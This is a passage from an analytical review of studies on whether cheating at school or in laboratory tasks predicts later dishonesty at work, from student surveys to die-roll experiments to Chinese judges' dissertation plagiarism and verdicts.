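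Guerrero-Dib and colleagues asked 1,203 students at a private university in northern Mexico how often they committed 27 kinds of academic dishonesty and how serious they considered each. The students also answered questions about their ethical conduct and attitudes at work and in private life. The researchers tested how well the answers about cheating predicted the answers about ethics.

How often students cheated explained 3.4% of the variation in workplace ethics, and how serious they considered cheating explained 10%. The percentage explained is the square of the correlation, so these figures are equivalent to correlations of about 0.18 and 0.32. Nonis and Swift's correlation of 0.66 explains 44%. When the researchers included both kinds of answer in the same analysis, how often students cheated no longer significantly predicted workplace ethics, but how serious they considered cheating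 in general still did.

A student's values may matter more than their record. Guerrero-Dib and colleagues suggest that people who consider breaking rules serious behave better both at university and at work, since both have rules. But the survey did not record whether the students had jobs. Nearly a third were in their first year, and about 70% lived with their parents. Students who have never worked can only imagine how they would behave at work, so their answers are close to being another opinion about dishonesty.

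The results for private life fit this suspicion. All the students could report what they had actually done in their private lives, and there how often they had cheated explained more of the variation (9%) than how serious they thought cheating was (5%).

Other surveys ask what people think of misconduct at work instead of whether they have committed it. *The Relationship between Students' Attitude toward Business Ethics and Academic Misbehaviors* reports that, among 133 business students, those who cheated more often in exams found unethical practices by employees more acceptable. So did students who were more often disrespectful or lazy in class. A student may find padding expenses acceptable without ever doing it, so the survey doesn't show how the students behaved at work.

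### What frankness adds

A simple model shows how much differences in frankness could add to a correlation. Suppose that a share *f* of the variation in each total comes from how willing people are to confess, and that the rest comes from what they actually did. Suppose also that frankness is unrelated to conduct. If actual conduct in the two settings correlates at *c*, the reported totals will correlate at

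f + (1 − f)c.

If *f* is 0.3 and actual conduct correlates at only 0.2, the reported correlation will be 0.44. To raise an actual correlation of 0.3 to Nonis and Swift's 0.66, *f* would have to be 0.51, so frankness would account for about half the variation in what people admitted. That seems high for a questionnaire, so frankness could explain a good deal of the gap but probably not all of it.

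Questionnaire answers can also reflect a person's general outlook. The students in Harding's survey estimated what percentage of their classmates cheated and what percentage of their co-workers broke company rules. These estimates correlated at 0.317, although they concerned two different groups. Some students may really have had dishonest classmates and co-workers. Others may think badly of people in general or tend to give high numbers.

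Comparing self-reports with other sources gives a better idea of how much self-reporting may inflate correlations. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, a meta-analysis of tests that employers use to predict misconduct, found a correlation of 0.42 between test scores and self-reported misconduct. The correlation was only 0.15 when misconduct was measured from employee records, and 0.11 when it was reported by other people. If Nonis and Swift's correlation fell in the same proportions, it would be between 0.17 and 0.24.

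That range is only a rough guide. Integrity tests differ from questions about cheating in college, and personnel files and colleagues miss misconduct that nobody noticed, which itself lowers correlations. The true figure probably lies between the one based on confessions and the one based on records. Even so, a drop this large is a good reason not to treat 0.66 as the strength of the link between actual conduct in college and at work.

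### Memory and student jobs

Sims asked MBA students about their undergraduate years, which for some may have been long ago. The correlation will be too low if students forgot some of their offences, but it may be too high if they remember the past in a way that suits their present view of themselves, because those who now feel honest will remember being honest then.

Respondents in these surveys also often held their jobs while still students. A student who is short of money or time can copy an assignment and falsify a timesheet in the same month, and may stop doing both when the shortage ends. Harding's students had more substantial work experience than most, averaging nearly seven months of full-time work in the past year, and 40% of the sample described a situation in an engineering job. But they were still alternating between work and study, so their answers could not show how they would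 behave ten years into a career.

Length of experience can also create a correlation. If a survey asks whether people have ever done something, older students have had more time to commit offences both at university and at work. A new student who has never had a job may look honest in both settings because they have had little opportunity to cheat.

*Profiling nursing students' dishonest behaviour* (Lovrić and Žvanut, 2022) reduced several of these problems. It surveyed 446 nursing students in Croatia and asked only about the last semester. Clinical training was compulsory, so every student could report on their behaviour both there and in the classroom. They answered online, at a time and place they chose, after their courses and exams had ended. Most kinds of classroom dishonesty were correlated with dishonesty in clinical training. The study found no reliable link for failing to report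 other students' cheating or, on the clinical side, for failing to follow guidelines.

Both measures came from the same questionnaire, so differences in how frank students were could still have strengthened the links. Students further into the course also reported more dishonesty, which may have contributed. The classroom list was very broad, and its most common offences included explaining to a classmate how to complete an assignment, which many teachers would encourage. The clinical list also included both trivial and dangerous acts. The most common was taking a plaster from the supply room, but inventing a patient's vital signs was among the top five.

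In the classroom, 91.3% of students reported two or more dishonest acts, compared with 32.5% in clinical training. At least 58.8% of all the students therefore reported two or more dishonest acts in the classroom but no more than one in clinical training. A hospital that rejected every applicant with two or more classroom offences would turn away nearly everyone, and most of those it rejected would have reported no more than one clinical offence.

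### Explanations the surveys leave open

The surveys establish that students who admit to more academic dishonesty tend to admit to more dishonesty at work. This holds in several countries and in fields as different as business and nursing, and a stable trait is one reasonable explanation. Kuncel went further and advised employers to look for someone else when a candidate has a record of academic dishonesty. But the survey respondents confessed anonymously, and most had probably never been caught. A disciplinary record identifies only students who were caught, who are a much smaller group.

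If there is a trait, it may be broader than dishonesty. Guerrero-Dib and colleagues describe a survey of 284 psychology students by Blankenship and Whitley (2000), in which those who cheated also reported more risky driving and alcohol and drug abuse. Driving too fast is reckless, but it doesn't involve deceiving anyone. Impulsive people might do more of all these things, and some people might also be more willing to admit to them.

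Harding and colleagues argue that cheating has causes within the person. They draw on the psychologists Beck and Ajzen, who held that past behaviour predicts future behaviour only as far as its causes stay the same. Harding and colleagues reason that high school and college are different situations, so if cheating in one predicts cheating in the other, something besides the situation must be responsible. In a 1964 survey of 5,422 college students, William Bowers found that 64% of those who had cheated in high school also cheated in college, compared with 33% of those who had not.

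The argument leaves out circumstances that stay the same when a person changes institutions. A student may start college with the same anxious parents and the same weakness in mathematics as before, and later take a job that needs no mathematics. To learn whether the cheating stops, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after a change like that.

The evidence that cheating itself causes dishonesty elsewhere is weaker still. Guerrero-Dib and colleagues assume that discouraging academic dishonesty will improve students' conduct at work and in daily life. *The carryover effects of college dishonesty on the professional workplace dishonest behaviors* also calls for universities to act, but concedes there is no guarantee this will make graduates more trustworthy.

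Guerrero-Dib and colleagues propose surveying successive classes repeatedly. This would reduce memory errors, but the results would still depend on how willing people are to admit cheating, and someone who readily admits it at 20 may do so again at 30. To remove that problem, researchers need evidence of school or workplace cheating that does not rely on the person's own account.

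## Cheating on small paid tasks and conduct outside the laboratory

Economists give people a chance to lie for money and then check how the same people behave elsewhere, so they don't have to rely on confessions. Most use a version of a task that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi tried on Swiss university students. Each student rolled a die in private and reported the result, and the researchers paid according to the report without seeing the die. Hanna and Wang (2014) note in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* that 62% of the reports were of the two highest numbers, compared with the roughly 33% expected if everyone had been honest.

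### What a single roll reveals

In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016) gave a simplified die-roll task to 279 bus and tram passengers in Lyon. The die had three colours, each equally likely to come up. Each passenger rolled it in a sealed cup that let only them see the result, then entered a colour on a tablet. Entering blue earned nothing, yellow €3 and red €5.

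Red paid the top prize, and 145 passengers reported rolling it. If everyone had been honest, about 93 would have. Luck cannot plausibly explain the 52 extra reports, so some passengers must have lied. But nobody gains by hiding a red, so about 93 of the 145 really had rolled one. A passenger who reported red was therefore more likely to be telling the truth than lying.

Only 31 passengers reported blue, the worst result. If a third of the honest passengers rolled blue and nobody else reported it, about 93 passengers, or 33% of the group, were honest. Dai and colleagues estimate that at most 28% would have claimed red whatever they rolled. The rest lied by less than they could have, for example by reporting yellow after rolling blue.

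We can work out how much this uncertainty weakens correlations. Suppose that 28% of people always claim the top prize and everyone else tells the truth. As before, let *d* be the share of liars, *p* the chance of a real win and *q* the share of people who claim one. The correlation between being a liar and claiming a win is then

√(d(1 − p)/q),

which is √(0.28 × 0.667/0.52), or 0.60. Any correlation between lying and conduct elsewhere shrinks by the same factor. If the true correlation between lying and fare dodging were 0.5, researchers would expect to find only 0.3, even with a perfect record of each person's journeys.

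Repeating the roll or toss makes one person's cheating easier to detect. An honest person has less than a 0.1% chance of winning ten coin tosses out of ten, as the economist Michel Maréchal notes in the University of Michigan's *‘Harmless’ cheating in the lab linked to misbehavior in real life*. Hanna and Wang asked people in India to roll a die 42 times and paid them for the total they reported. Honest totals would average 147 points, with a standard deviation of about 11.1.

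The extra rolls help less when people cheat less. The university students in Hanna and Wang's study had totals with a standard deviation of 21.0, so luck accounts for at most 28% of the variation between them (the square of 11.1/21.0). Government nurses cheated much less, and their totals had a standard deviation of only 13.5. Luck could account for 68% of that variation, which leaves a reliability of about 0.32. A single roll in the example above has a reliability of 0.36 (the square of 0.60), so the nurses' 42 rolls ranked them by honesty no better than one roll would rank a group that cheated more.

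### Fare dodgers in Lyon

Recruiters for Dai and colleagues waited at a stop outside Lyon's main railway station and approached passengers at random as they got off. They invited only people without a monthly pass, because pass holders cannot evade the fare. They said the study was about transport, promised at least €25 in vouchers, and asked people to keep their used tickets so that the researchers could replace them. After the tasks, an assistant offered each passenger a free day pass in exchange for a validated ticket. Of the 244 people recruited, 102 could not show one.

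This is a good measure because the passengers had paid or not paid before they heard of the study, and anyone with a ticket had a reason to show it. A few may have thrown their tickets away, but the passengers had walked only 60 metres from the stop.

Among passengers without a ticket, 64% reported red, compared with 46% of ticket holders. Once lucky rolls are accounted for, an estimated 46% of those without a ticket would have claimed red whatever they rolled, compared with 19% of ticket holders. The difference between the groups is large, but one passenger's report is weak evidence of whether that passenger had a ticket. Exactly half of the 130 passengers who reported red had no ticket, as did about a third of the 114 who reported another colour.

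The passengers also said how many trips in ten they usually made without paying. Those who admitted to at least one were about as likely to report red as those who said they never dodged fares, but less likely to report blue. The ticket check predicted die-roll reports better than self-reported fare-dodging did.

Another task gave the opposite result. Passengers decided whether to buy a €1.70 ticket for each of seven journeys on an imaginary bus, knowing that no inspector would come. Self-declared fare dodgers travelled without paying on 50% of the journeys, compared with 18% for people who said they never dodged. The gap was smaller when passengers were grouped by whether they had a real ticket: those with one travelled without paying on 28% of the journeys, and those without one on 45%.

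Dai and colleagues think this is because they could see who had cheated on the imaginary bus but not who had lied about the die. Their evidence comes from 33 passengers who had no ticket but claimed never to travel without one. In the die task, 64% of them reported red, the same share as among ticketless passengers who admitted dodging fares. On the imaginary bus, they skipped the fare on only 23% of journeys. People who care about looking honest may deny dodging fares and also behave well when someone can check. If so, questionnaire answers and behaviour in a task that researchers can check will agree partly because both reflect concern for reputation, just as two confessions can correlate more strongly because some people are franker than others.

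The researchers recruited another 35 people at the fines office, just after they had paid a fine for travelling without a valid ticket. These people reported red only 43% of the time, and their reports as a group were statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. They cheated clearly less than the other passengers without a ticket. But on the imaginary bus they skipped the fare on 42% of journeys, about as often as the others.

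A fine may briefly remind people of the rules, or of the penalty for breaking them. Fare dodgers who turn up to pay may also be more honest than those who never do, although Dai and colleagues point out that such people should have behaved better on the imaginary bus too. The study had 35 participants, too few to settle the matter. Oddly, 13 of them said that they made none of ten trips without a ticket. Some may have meant that they rarely did it, since the question asked for an average.

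### Nurses who missed work

Hanna and Wang had a better record of conduct over time. In an earlier experiment in the Indian state of Karnataka, fieldworkers made surprise visits to health centres between 2010 and 2012 to see which staff were there. Nurses were present on only 49% of visits, although the state paid them for the days they missed. When the experiment raised nurses' attendance, babies had higher birth weights.

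Hanna and Wang then gave the dice task to 165 of these nurses, paying them in sweets because they could not pay government workers in cash. Nurses with totals above the median were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent on a given visit. The average nurse was absent for about half the visits, so this is roughly the difference between missing 55% and missing 48%.

Some centres might have been lax about attendance and rules for all staff. But Hanna and Wang found that a nurse's dice total was not related to the attendance of the doctor at the same centre, which makes it more likely that the link reflects something about the nurse. Most of the visits came before the dice task, though, so the dice totals were mostly compared with past absences. Getting away with absence for years might have made a nurse more willing to lie about a die.

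The nurses' answers to questions about corruption predicted their attendance less well than their dice totals did. The nurses were asked whether they agreed with statements such as that it is possible to run a business in India without paying bribes, and their answers were unrelated to both their attendance and their dice totals.

### Choosing public service in India and avoiding it in Denmark

Hanna and Wang also gave the dice task to 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore and asked whether they wanted to work for the government. 43% did. Students with dice totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely than the others to want a government job. Wang told The Harvard Crimson, in *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013), that the results might not apply outside India.

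In Denmark they were the reverse. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. The students played a mind game like Thielmann and colleagues', claiming matches between a number they were thinking of and a die roll on the screen. Each student played 40 rounds, so the researchers could apply the formula for a group's dishonesty rate to each student's results. A student who claimed 20 matches out of 40, for example, would have an estimated cheat rate of (1/2 − 1/6)/(5/6), or 40%. Honest students would average fewer than seven matches, but the actual average was almost 21. Roughly one student in six hardly ever cheated, and about one in five cheated nearly every time.

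Students who ranked public administration among their two favourite kinds of job cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* describes a "very strong" negative relationship between dishonesty in a dice game and public service motivation among 441 prospective public employees in Denmark. Barfort and colleagues also measured this motivation with a questionnaire, and the scores explained only 4% of the variation in cheating, a correlation of about −0.2.

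The contrast between India and Denmark makes sense if dishonest people tend to care more about money and go where they expect to make most of it. Hanna and Wang's model of the choice says that people apply for a government job when

government pay + other benefits > private pay.

The other benefits include the satisfaction of serving the public and whatever the person can gain through corruption. Where officials have many chances to take bribes, or to collect a salary without turning up, a government job is worth more to a dishonest person than to an honest one. According to Barfort and colleagues, Danish officials also have serious opportunities for corruption but rarely take them. In many developing countries with a lot of corruption, government jobs also pay better than private ones. In Denmark, a new graduate in these subjects earns about 5,000 kroner (roughly $830) a month more in the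 private sector, so someone who cares mainly about money has good reason to avoid the civil service.

Barfort and colleagues tested the role of pay by asking the students to choose between their favourite public job and their favourite private one at nine different salary gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner more, students who still chose the public job cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for those who chose the private job. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more, the students who chose it cheated more than the others. The choices were hypothetical. Few students chose the worse-paid job when the gap was widest, so the figures at the extremes are imprecise.

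The students' generosity also fits this explanation. In both countries, students could give some of their money to charity, and those who kept more cheated more. The less generous students preferred government jobs in India and private jobs in Denmark. Accounting for generosity and how much students valued pay reduced the Danish difference in cheating by 30%, so most of it remains unexplained.

Neither team varied the opportunities for corruption, so that part of the explanation is still an inference. The students also differed in more than nationality, since most of those in Bangalore studied commerce at mid-tier universities, while the Danes studied subjects that supply much of Denmark's senior civil service.

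These results are also based on the careers students said they wanted. Barfort and colleagues later obtained first-job records for 155 of their students. The difference in cheating between those who had entered public service and those who hadn't was about the same size as before, but with so few people it was not statistically significant. Even a firm result would not show how honestly they behaved in those jobs. The results overall do suggest that a lasting tendency to cheat can lead people towards a career in one country and away from it in another, so an employer cannot assume that a pattern found elsewhere applies to its own applicants.

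### Coins, classrooms and overpayments

*Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2015) came closest to connecting these tasks with education. In the study, 162 pupils aged 12 to 20 at two Swiss schools each received an envelope of ten half-franc coins. They tossed the coins behind a partition and were allowed to keep those that landed heads. They took 63% of the coins, which implies that they lied about roughly a quarter of the tosses that landed tails.

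Their teachers, who were out of the room, separately rated how often each pupil disrupted lessons, failed to do homework and missed school. Pupils who took more than five coins had worse average ratings on all three, by 61 to 72%. The correlations were statistically significant for disruption and homework but not for absence. After accounting for age, gender, background and cognitive ability, a pupil who took ten coins scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on overall misbehaviour than one who took five. That is a sizeable gap between two extremes, but for pupils in general the number of coins taken added little to the prediction, raising the share of variation in misbehaviour explained from 30% to 33%.

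Luck again makes the link look weaker than it is. About 38% of honest pupils would get more than five heads, so the group of presumed cheats must have included many who told the truth.

Dai and colleagues object that breaking school rules is different from dishonesty. A pupil who talks through a lesson, for example, deceives nobody. The results on the coin task and the ratings may both reflect impulsiveness or a general disregard for rules. Nobody recorded whether the pupils copied in exams or handed in other people's homework. The result also fits poorly with the work of Keller and Kiss, who surveyed Hungarian adolescents and found no consistent link between dishonesty and disruptive behaviour.

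Keeping money paid to you by mistake is a closer match to lying about a coin toss. Jan Potters and Jan Stoop tested this in *Do Cheaters in the Lab also Cheat in the Field?* (2016). Cohn and Maréchal report that, in this study, people who had cheated in the laboratory were less likely to say they had been overpaid.

Dai and colleagues used the same trick on students who had just done the die task, putting an extra €5 in their payment envelopes. The amount they had earned was still on the screen, and the researchers had reminded them to check the money. Of 180 students, 147 kept the extra €5. Of those who kept it, 71% had reported red, compared with 39% of the 33 who gave it back. Some of the 147 probably kept the money only because they never counted it, which would make the link between reporting red and keeping the money look weaker than it is.

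Cohn and Maréchal mention two more groups in which cheating on such tasks was associated with misconduct. Indian milk sellers who cheated were more likely to water down their milk, and inmates of a maximum-security prison who claimed more winning coin tosses had worse records of offences such as possessing drugs and attacking guards. But attacking a guard, like disrupting a lesson, involves no deception.

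### Tasks that predicted little

Some other tasks did not predict conduct outside the laboratory. In one game, students in Hanna and Wang's study told another student which of two options would pay that student more, and could earn more themselves by lying. Students who lied every time were no more likely than others to want a government job. Their dice totals were only slightly higher, and the difference could easily have been chance. One reason may be that the victim was a fellow student instead of a research budget. Another may be that the people running the session could see who had lied.

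Students' behavior in a bribery game with 60 Indonesian students also did not predict who wanted a government job. In the economist John List's study of market traders, cheating in an abstract laboratory task had little relation to cheating in the market. But that comparison included only 17 sellers, and in a sample that small, even a true correlation of 0.4 would usually not be statistically significant.

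The positive results can also look broader than they are. *Who Cheats?* (Keller and Kiss, 2024) lists tax evasion among the behaviours that correlate with cheating on these tasks. It cites a study by Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz, which compared 23 countries and found that people cheated more where tax evasion, corruption and political fraud were common. That pattern could exist even if, within each country, tax evaders were no more likely than other people to lie about a die roll.

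### How much of the weakness is noise

The table gives the main results as correlations, roughly converted from the published figures. Those for nurses, pupils and Indian students also account for other characteristics. The last column estimates what each correlation would be if luck played no part in the task. For the pupils, the estimate uses a spread inferred from the published confidence interval for the average number of coins.

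| Group | People | Outcome | Source of the outcome | Correlation | Without luck in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon passengers | 244 | Had no valid ticket | Ticket check | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Lyon students | 180 | Kept an overpayment | Observation | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Indian nurses | 165 | Absent on a given visit | Surprise visits | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Swiss pupils | 162 | Misbehaved at school | Teachers' ratings | 0.20 | 0.38 |
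| Indian students | 660 | Wanted a government job | Own answer | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Danish students | 862 | Preferred public administration | Own answer | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Luck in the task weakens the correlations for passengers and pupils considerably, but correcting for it does not make them strong. The corrected correlations for fare dodging and the overpayment are close to the 0.33 that Hartshorne and May's tests of different kinds might have shown without measurement error. The samples are small, so the true values could be quite different. For the passengers, the 95% confidence interval on the uncorrected correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.30.

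Noise in the outcome measures may hide more of the link. A ticket check covers a single journey, and 65 of the 142 ticket holders in Lyon admitted that they travelled without paying on at least one trip in ten. Dai and colleagues therefore counted many regular fare dodgers as honest. The nurses' attendance was also measured on a single visit, when a nurse might be absent because of a sick child or a missed bus. Her attendance over several years would probably be more strongly linked to her honesty.

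An imprecise task can't explain the weak link with job preferences in the Danish study. Each student made 40 guesses and there was a great deal of cheating, so luck accounts for only about 3% of the variation in their estimated cheat rates. But people choose careers for many reasons unrelated to honesty, so a weak link with a career preference is compatible with a strong and lasting tendency to cheat.

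Similarity between the cheating task and the other conduct may explain some of the differences in the table. Keeping an overpayment involved the same researchers on the same day and a similar sum of money, and it has one of the strongest links. Missing work in a rural health centre has little in common with rolling a die for sweets, and its link is among the weakest. School misbehaviour doesn't fit this pattern. It resembles the coin task even less than fare dodging does, but its correlation is at least as high. However, the teachers' ratings covered months of conduct and the ticket check covered only one journey, which gave the ratings an advantage unrelated to similarity.

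## Plagiarism records and later careers

Written records can cover decades of a person's life. A dissertation stays in the library after its author has become a judge, and courts and medical boards keep records of what professionals do later. Researchers who compare these records can study conduct with more at stake than a few euros.

Plagiarism usually enters the record only when someone exposes it, and exposure changes the plagiarist's career. Caixin Global's *Chinese universities revoke academic degrees of two celebrity writers over plagiarism* (2026) reports that both writers lost their master's degrees and academic positions. If people in their situation later behaved badly at work, we couldn't tell whether the cause was dishonesty or the loss of a job and a reputation. Plagiarism that nobody noticed at the time avoids this problem, because the plagiarist never lost a job or reputation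 over it.

### Half a million dissertations

Liu, Peng and Wang (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples*, found a lot of unnoticed plagiarism in Chinese dissertations. Students in China must write a dissertation to get a degree, and the Ministry of Education requires universities to publish postgraduate dissertations through CNKI, a state-owned academic database. Before the 2010s, most sources existed only in print and examiners had few ways to check them, so a student could copy from an obscure thesis at little risk. Liu and colleagues ran a recent version of CNKI's detection software on more than half a million dissertations, many of which had never been checked this way.

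The software compares each dissertation line by line with earlier journals, books, theses, newspapers and web pages, and flags both exact copies and close paraphrases. The researchers used a version of the score that leaves out properly cited text and the author's own earlier work. On average, 7.7% of the text was copied. In about 14% of dissertations, the copied share exceeded 15%, the most common limit for awarding a degree.

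A high score might reflect poor scholarship rather than dishonesty, so the researchers compared the scores with behaviour in a paid cheating task. They surveyed 387 people, mostly legal professionals, who had uploaded their dissertations when applying for a job at a research institute. Each person rolled a die ten times in private and reported the number of sixes. A six earned 5 yuan on the first nine rolls and 20 yuan on the last.

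People who reported more sixes had copied more of their dissertations. The coefficients were between 0.26 and 0.30, depending on which other characteristics the analysis took into account. They are not correlations. Liu and colleagues put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 0.27 means that the predicted plagiarism score is 0.27 higher for someone at the top of the dice scale than for someone at the bottom. For the simplest analysis, which used only the dice, we can work out the correlation from the coefficient and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance). Dividing 0.270 by 0.063 gives t = 4.3, and with n people the correlation is

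t/√(t² + n − 2) = 4.3/√(4.3² + 385) = 0.21.

That is close to the correlations for bus passengers in Lyon and pupils in Switzerland. As in those studies, luck makes the measured link weaker than the real one. The researchers counted anyone who reported more than two sixes as a "high reporter", but about 22% of honest people would roll that many.

The applicants' stated views on honesty were a much poorer guide. Their answers about expense claims, leaking information and paying someone to sit an exam had no reliable link with plagiarism. Those who were more accepting of paying someone to write a thesis had copied more, but this link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared people with similar backgrounds, such as the same university and subject. The researchers had promised that the answers would not affect the job applications, but applicants may still have wanted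 to look respectable. The views on corruption that Hanna and Wang's nurses expressed were also a poor guide.

Less orderly people and those with lower grades also tended to have higher plagiarism scores, so some copying may reflect disorganised notes or difficulty with the work. Liu and colleagues believe the score mainly captures a tendency to be dishonest, but they describe it as a record of behaviour, not a measure of a trait.

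### Entering public service and rising in it

The researchers then looked for the dissertation writers among people who had passed the national civil service exam between 2014 and 2022, and among judges named in court verdicts. They found about 60,000 civil servants and 61,000 judges. For comparison, they randomly sampled classmates from the same universities, subjects and years.

Among public officials, 19% had copied more than 15% of their dissertation, compared with 14% of the others. After accounting for university, subject, year and some personal characteristics, officials had copied 1.2 percentage points more of their text, or about 16% more than average. The gap was slightly larger in the analysis and results than in background sections such as the literature review, so it did not come only from borrowing a few routine paragraphs.

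This is a small difference between individuals. The gap of 1.2 percentage points is about an eighth of the scores' standard deviation of 9.6 points, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.05. The direction matches Hanna and Wang's finding in India, where students who cheated more were keener on government jobs, and is the opposite of the Danish finding.

If dishonest people are attracted by opportunities for corruption, the gap should be largest in jobs that offer the most. Tax and customs officials, who handle money owed to the state, had copied about 2 percentage points more than their classmates. The gap was 1.2 points for judges, 1.1 for law enforcement and 0.9 for other administrators. This pattern fits only partly, because police officers can also take bribes, and the researchers did not measure opportunities for corruption. They also could not tell whether students who plagiarise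 are more likely to want government jobs or more likely to be selected for them. Greater academic ability does not seem to explain the gap, which remained when they accounted for scholarships and attendance at an elite university.

Officials who had plagiarised also rose faster. Liu and colleagues compared the ranks of people five years after they had joined the same government unit in the same year. On average, plagiarists ranked 9% higher than their colleagues. The difference was 15% for tax officials and 12% for customs officials. Because most of these officials were still near the bottom of the 27-step scale for civil servants, 9% was only about a fifth of one step.

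Better work might explain faster promotion, but the researchers could check this only for judges. When they accounted for each judge's caseload, share of major cases, appeal rate and number of junior judges mentored, the difference fell from 9% to 7%. Something else about these judges helped them, perhaps a greater willingness to please superiors or trade favours, but the researchers couldn't identify it from the promotion records.

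### Using caseloads in place of random assignment

Entering public service and getting promoted are not misconduct, so Liu and colleagues used a collection of more than 140 million court verdicts to study how plagiarists behaved once they had power. Most Chinese cases have a single judge and there are no juries, so one person's honesty can affect the result. The losing side pays the court fees, so the division of fees shows who won. A company that pays 20% of the fees has a win rate of 80%.

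Simply comparing the verdicts of plagiarists with those of other judges could be misleading. For example, a court might give plagiarists more disputes in which a state-owned company has the stronger case, so those companies would win more often before those judges even if every judge were fair. An experiment would avoid this by assigning cases to judges at random. The researchers instead used changes in how busy the judges were.

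Each court divides its judges by field, such as contracts or intellectual property. The more open cases the judges in a field who had plagiarised already have, the more likely a new case is to go to someone else. Litigants have little control over which judges are busy that week, so the cases that arrive when these judges are busy should be similar to those that arrive when they are not.

Suppose that judges who plagiarized receive 55% of new cases when they are less busy and 45% when they are busier, and that larger firms win 34.4% of cases in the first situation and 34.0% in the second. The difference of 0.4 percentage points comes from changing the judge in 10% of cases, so moving a case to a plagiarist raises the larger firm's chance of winning by an estimated 4 percentage points (0.4 ÷ 0.10).

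Liu and colleagues made a more elaborate version of this calculation, called an instrumental variable analysis. They measured availability by the number of open cases held by the least busy plagiarist in the same court, field and week. They compared weeks within the same court and field, and accounted for nationwide changes over time. The estimated chance of getting a plagiarist was unrelated to the amount of money at stake, the size and ownership of the companies, or whether the parties had top lawyers.

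The method also requires that caseloads affect verdicts only by changing who hears the case. That might not be true if the whole court is busy when its plagiarists are, since rushed judges may write less careful decisions. But rushed decisions would then be most common when plagiarists were getting fewer new cases. That would make plagiarists look more careful than they are, but the researchers found that they looked less careful.

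The table shows the estimated difference a plagiarist made, with 95% confidence intervals for the trials that courts livestreamed to the public.

| Outcome | All trials | Livestreamed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Larger firm's win rate | +4.1 points | +0.6 points (−1.8 to 3.0) |
| State-owned company's win rate | +5.6 points | +0.5 points (−0.3 to 1.3) |
| Government's win rate against citizens | +4.5 points | No such trials |
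| Appeals | +2.4 points | +0.3 points (−2.4 to 3.0) |
| Use of discretionary legal provisions | +6.8 points | +0.1 points (−1.1 to 1.3) |
| Length of the judge's reasoning | −37 words | +6 words (−14 to 26) |

Relative to the averages, powerful litigants did 10 to 15% better before judges who had plagiarized, and appeals were 18% more common. For larger firms, the win rate was about 38% instead of 34%. That difference is too small for a lawyer to identify a plagiarist from ten verdicts, but over thousands of cases it puts smaller firms at a serious disadvantage.

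The plagiarists' favouritism towards the powerful is unlikely to have corrected an existing bias against them, because the plagiarists also did worse on measures of quality. Losing parties appealed their rulings more often. The plagiarists also gave shorter reasons and relied more on provisions that left the decision to their discretion, a practice earlier research had linked to favouritism. Anti-corruption bodies investigated them somewhat more often than other judges.

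### Trials on camera

Since 2016, Chinese courts have had to livestream trials unless they involve matters such as state secrets or privacy, but many courts lack the equipment or staff. In the trials that were livestreamed, plagiarists gave larger firms and state-owned companies little or no advantage. For these outcomes, and for discretionary provisions and the length of the reasoning, the confidence intervals for livestreamed trials exclude the estimates for all trials. The interval for appeals is wide enough that plagiarists could have attracted as many extra appeals in livestreamed trials as they did overall. Courts livestreamed no cases against the government, so there is no evidence about those.

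A summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes the effects as "largely neutralized" by livestreaming, while the abstract of the paper by Liu and colleagues calls them "partly mitigated". The abstract's more cautious wording is better, given the gaps.

If cameras restrained the judges, the result supports both sides of the argument over whether traits or situations explain behavior. Judges who had copied more as students behaved differently from their colleagues years later, as we would expect if people differ in lasting ways. But the difference almost vanished when trials were livestreamed. Someone who saw only those trials would conclude that dissertation plagiarism had no bearing on how judges treat powerful litigants.

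This resembles the "if-then" patterns that Mischel described. Copying from an obscure thesis and favouring a state-owned company look very different, but in both cases a person breaks a rule for possible gain when nobody is likely to notice. If dishonesty carries over between similar situations, the low chance of exposure may be the similarity that matters here, rather than the setting or the kind of act.

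In *The real costs of plagiarism*, Abalkina and Libman (2020) found that Russian regions whose governors had plagiarised their doctoral theses made slower progress in building housing and extending broadband. Either corruption or incompetence could explain the delays. The livestreamed trials help to separate the two explanations for judges, because a judge who doesn't understand the law should make mistakes on camera too. The plagiarists' rulings differed much less from other judges' rulings on camera, which suggests that many plagiarists knew how to decide cases properly.

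However, judges have some influence over which trials courts livestream, so a judge who planned to favour a company might keep that trial off camera. Liu and colleagues found that livestreamed trials were similar to others in the money at stake and the kinds of litigant involved, but they couldn't observe whether a judge had taken a bribe or received a call from an official. They argue that the judges were acting strategically whether the cameras restrained them or they chose which trials to show. That is reasonable, but in the second case the same judge may not behave any better when watched.

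Mentors may also influence how judges rule. New judges spend about a year working with a senior judge, and those whose mentor had plagiarised later favoured powerful litigants more, even after the researchers accounted for the new judges' own plagiarism. The estimated increases were between 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points, but each was less than twice its standard error, so the evidence is weaker than for the main results. If the effect is real, a person with an honest record can become less fair by learning from a dishonest colleague, as the explanation based on incentives and norms predicts.

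Lawyers who had plagiarised also did better in front of judges who had also plagiarised. In contract disputes, this pairing added 2.3 percentage points to the client's win rate. The researchers could not tell whether the judges were favouring these lawyers or the lawyers were influencing the judges.

### What detection software changed

The comparisons between judges show that plagiarism predicts later conduct, but they do not show that plagiarising made anyone's conduct worse. Testing that requires something that stops some students from plagiarising but not other, similar students. The spread of CNKI's detection software came close. Liu and colleagues collected the dates when 120 elite universities began using detection software, mostly between 2013 and 2020. They compared the change at each university after it adopted the software with the change over the same period at universities that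 had not yet adopted it. This accounts for lasting differences between universities and for trends that affected all of them.

Introducing the checks reduced the average share of copied text by 0.9 percentage points, or about 12%. The decline was similar among students who had already enrolled, so it did not depend on dishonest applicants choosing another university.

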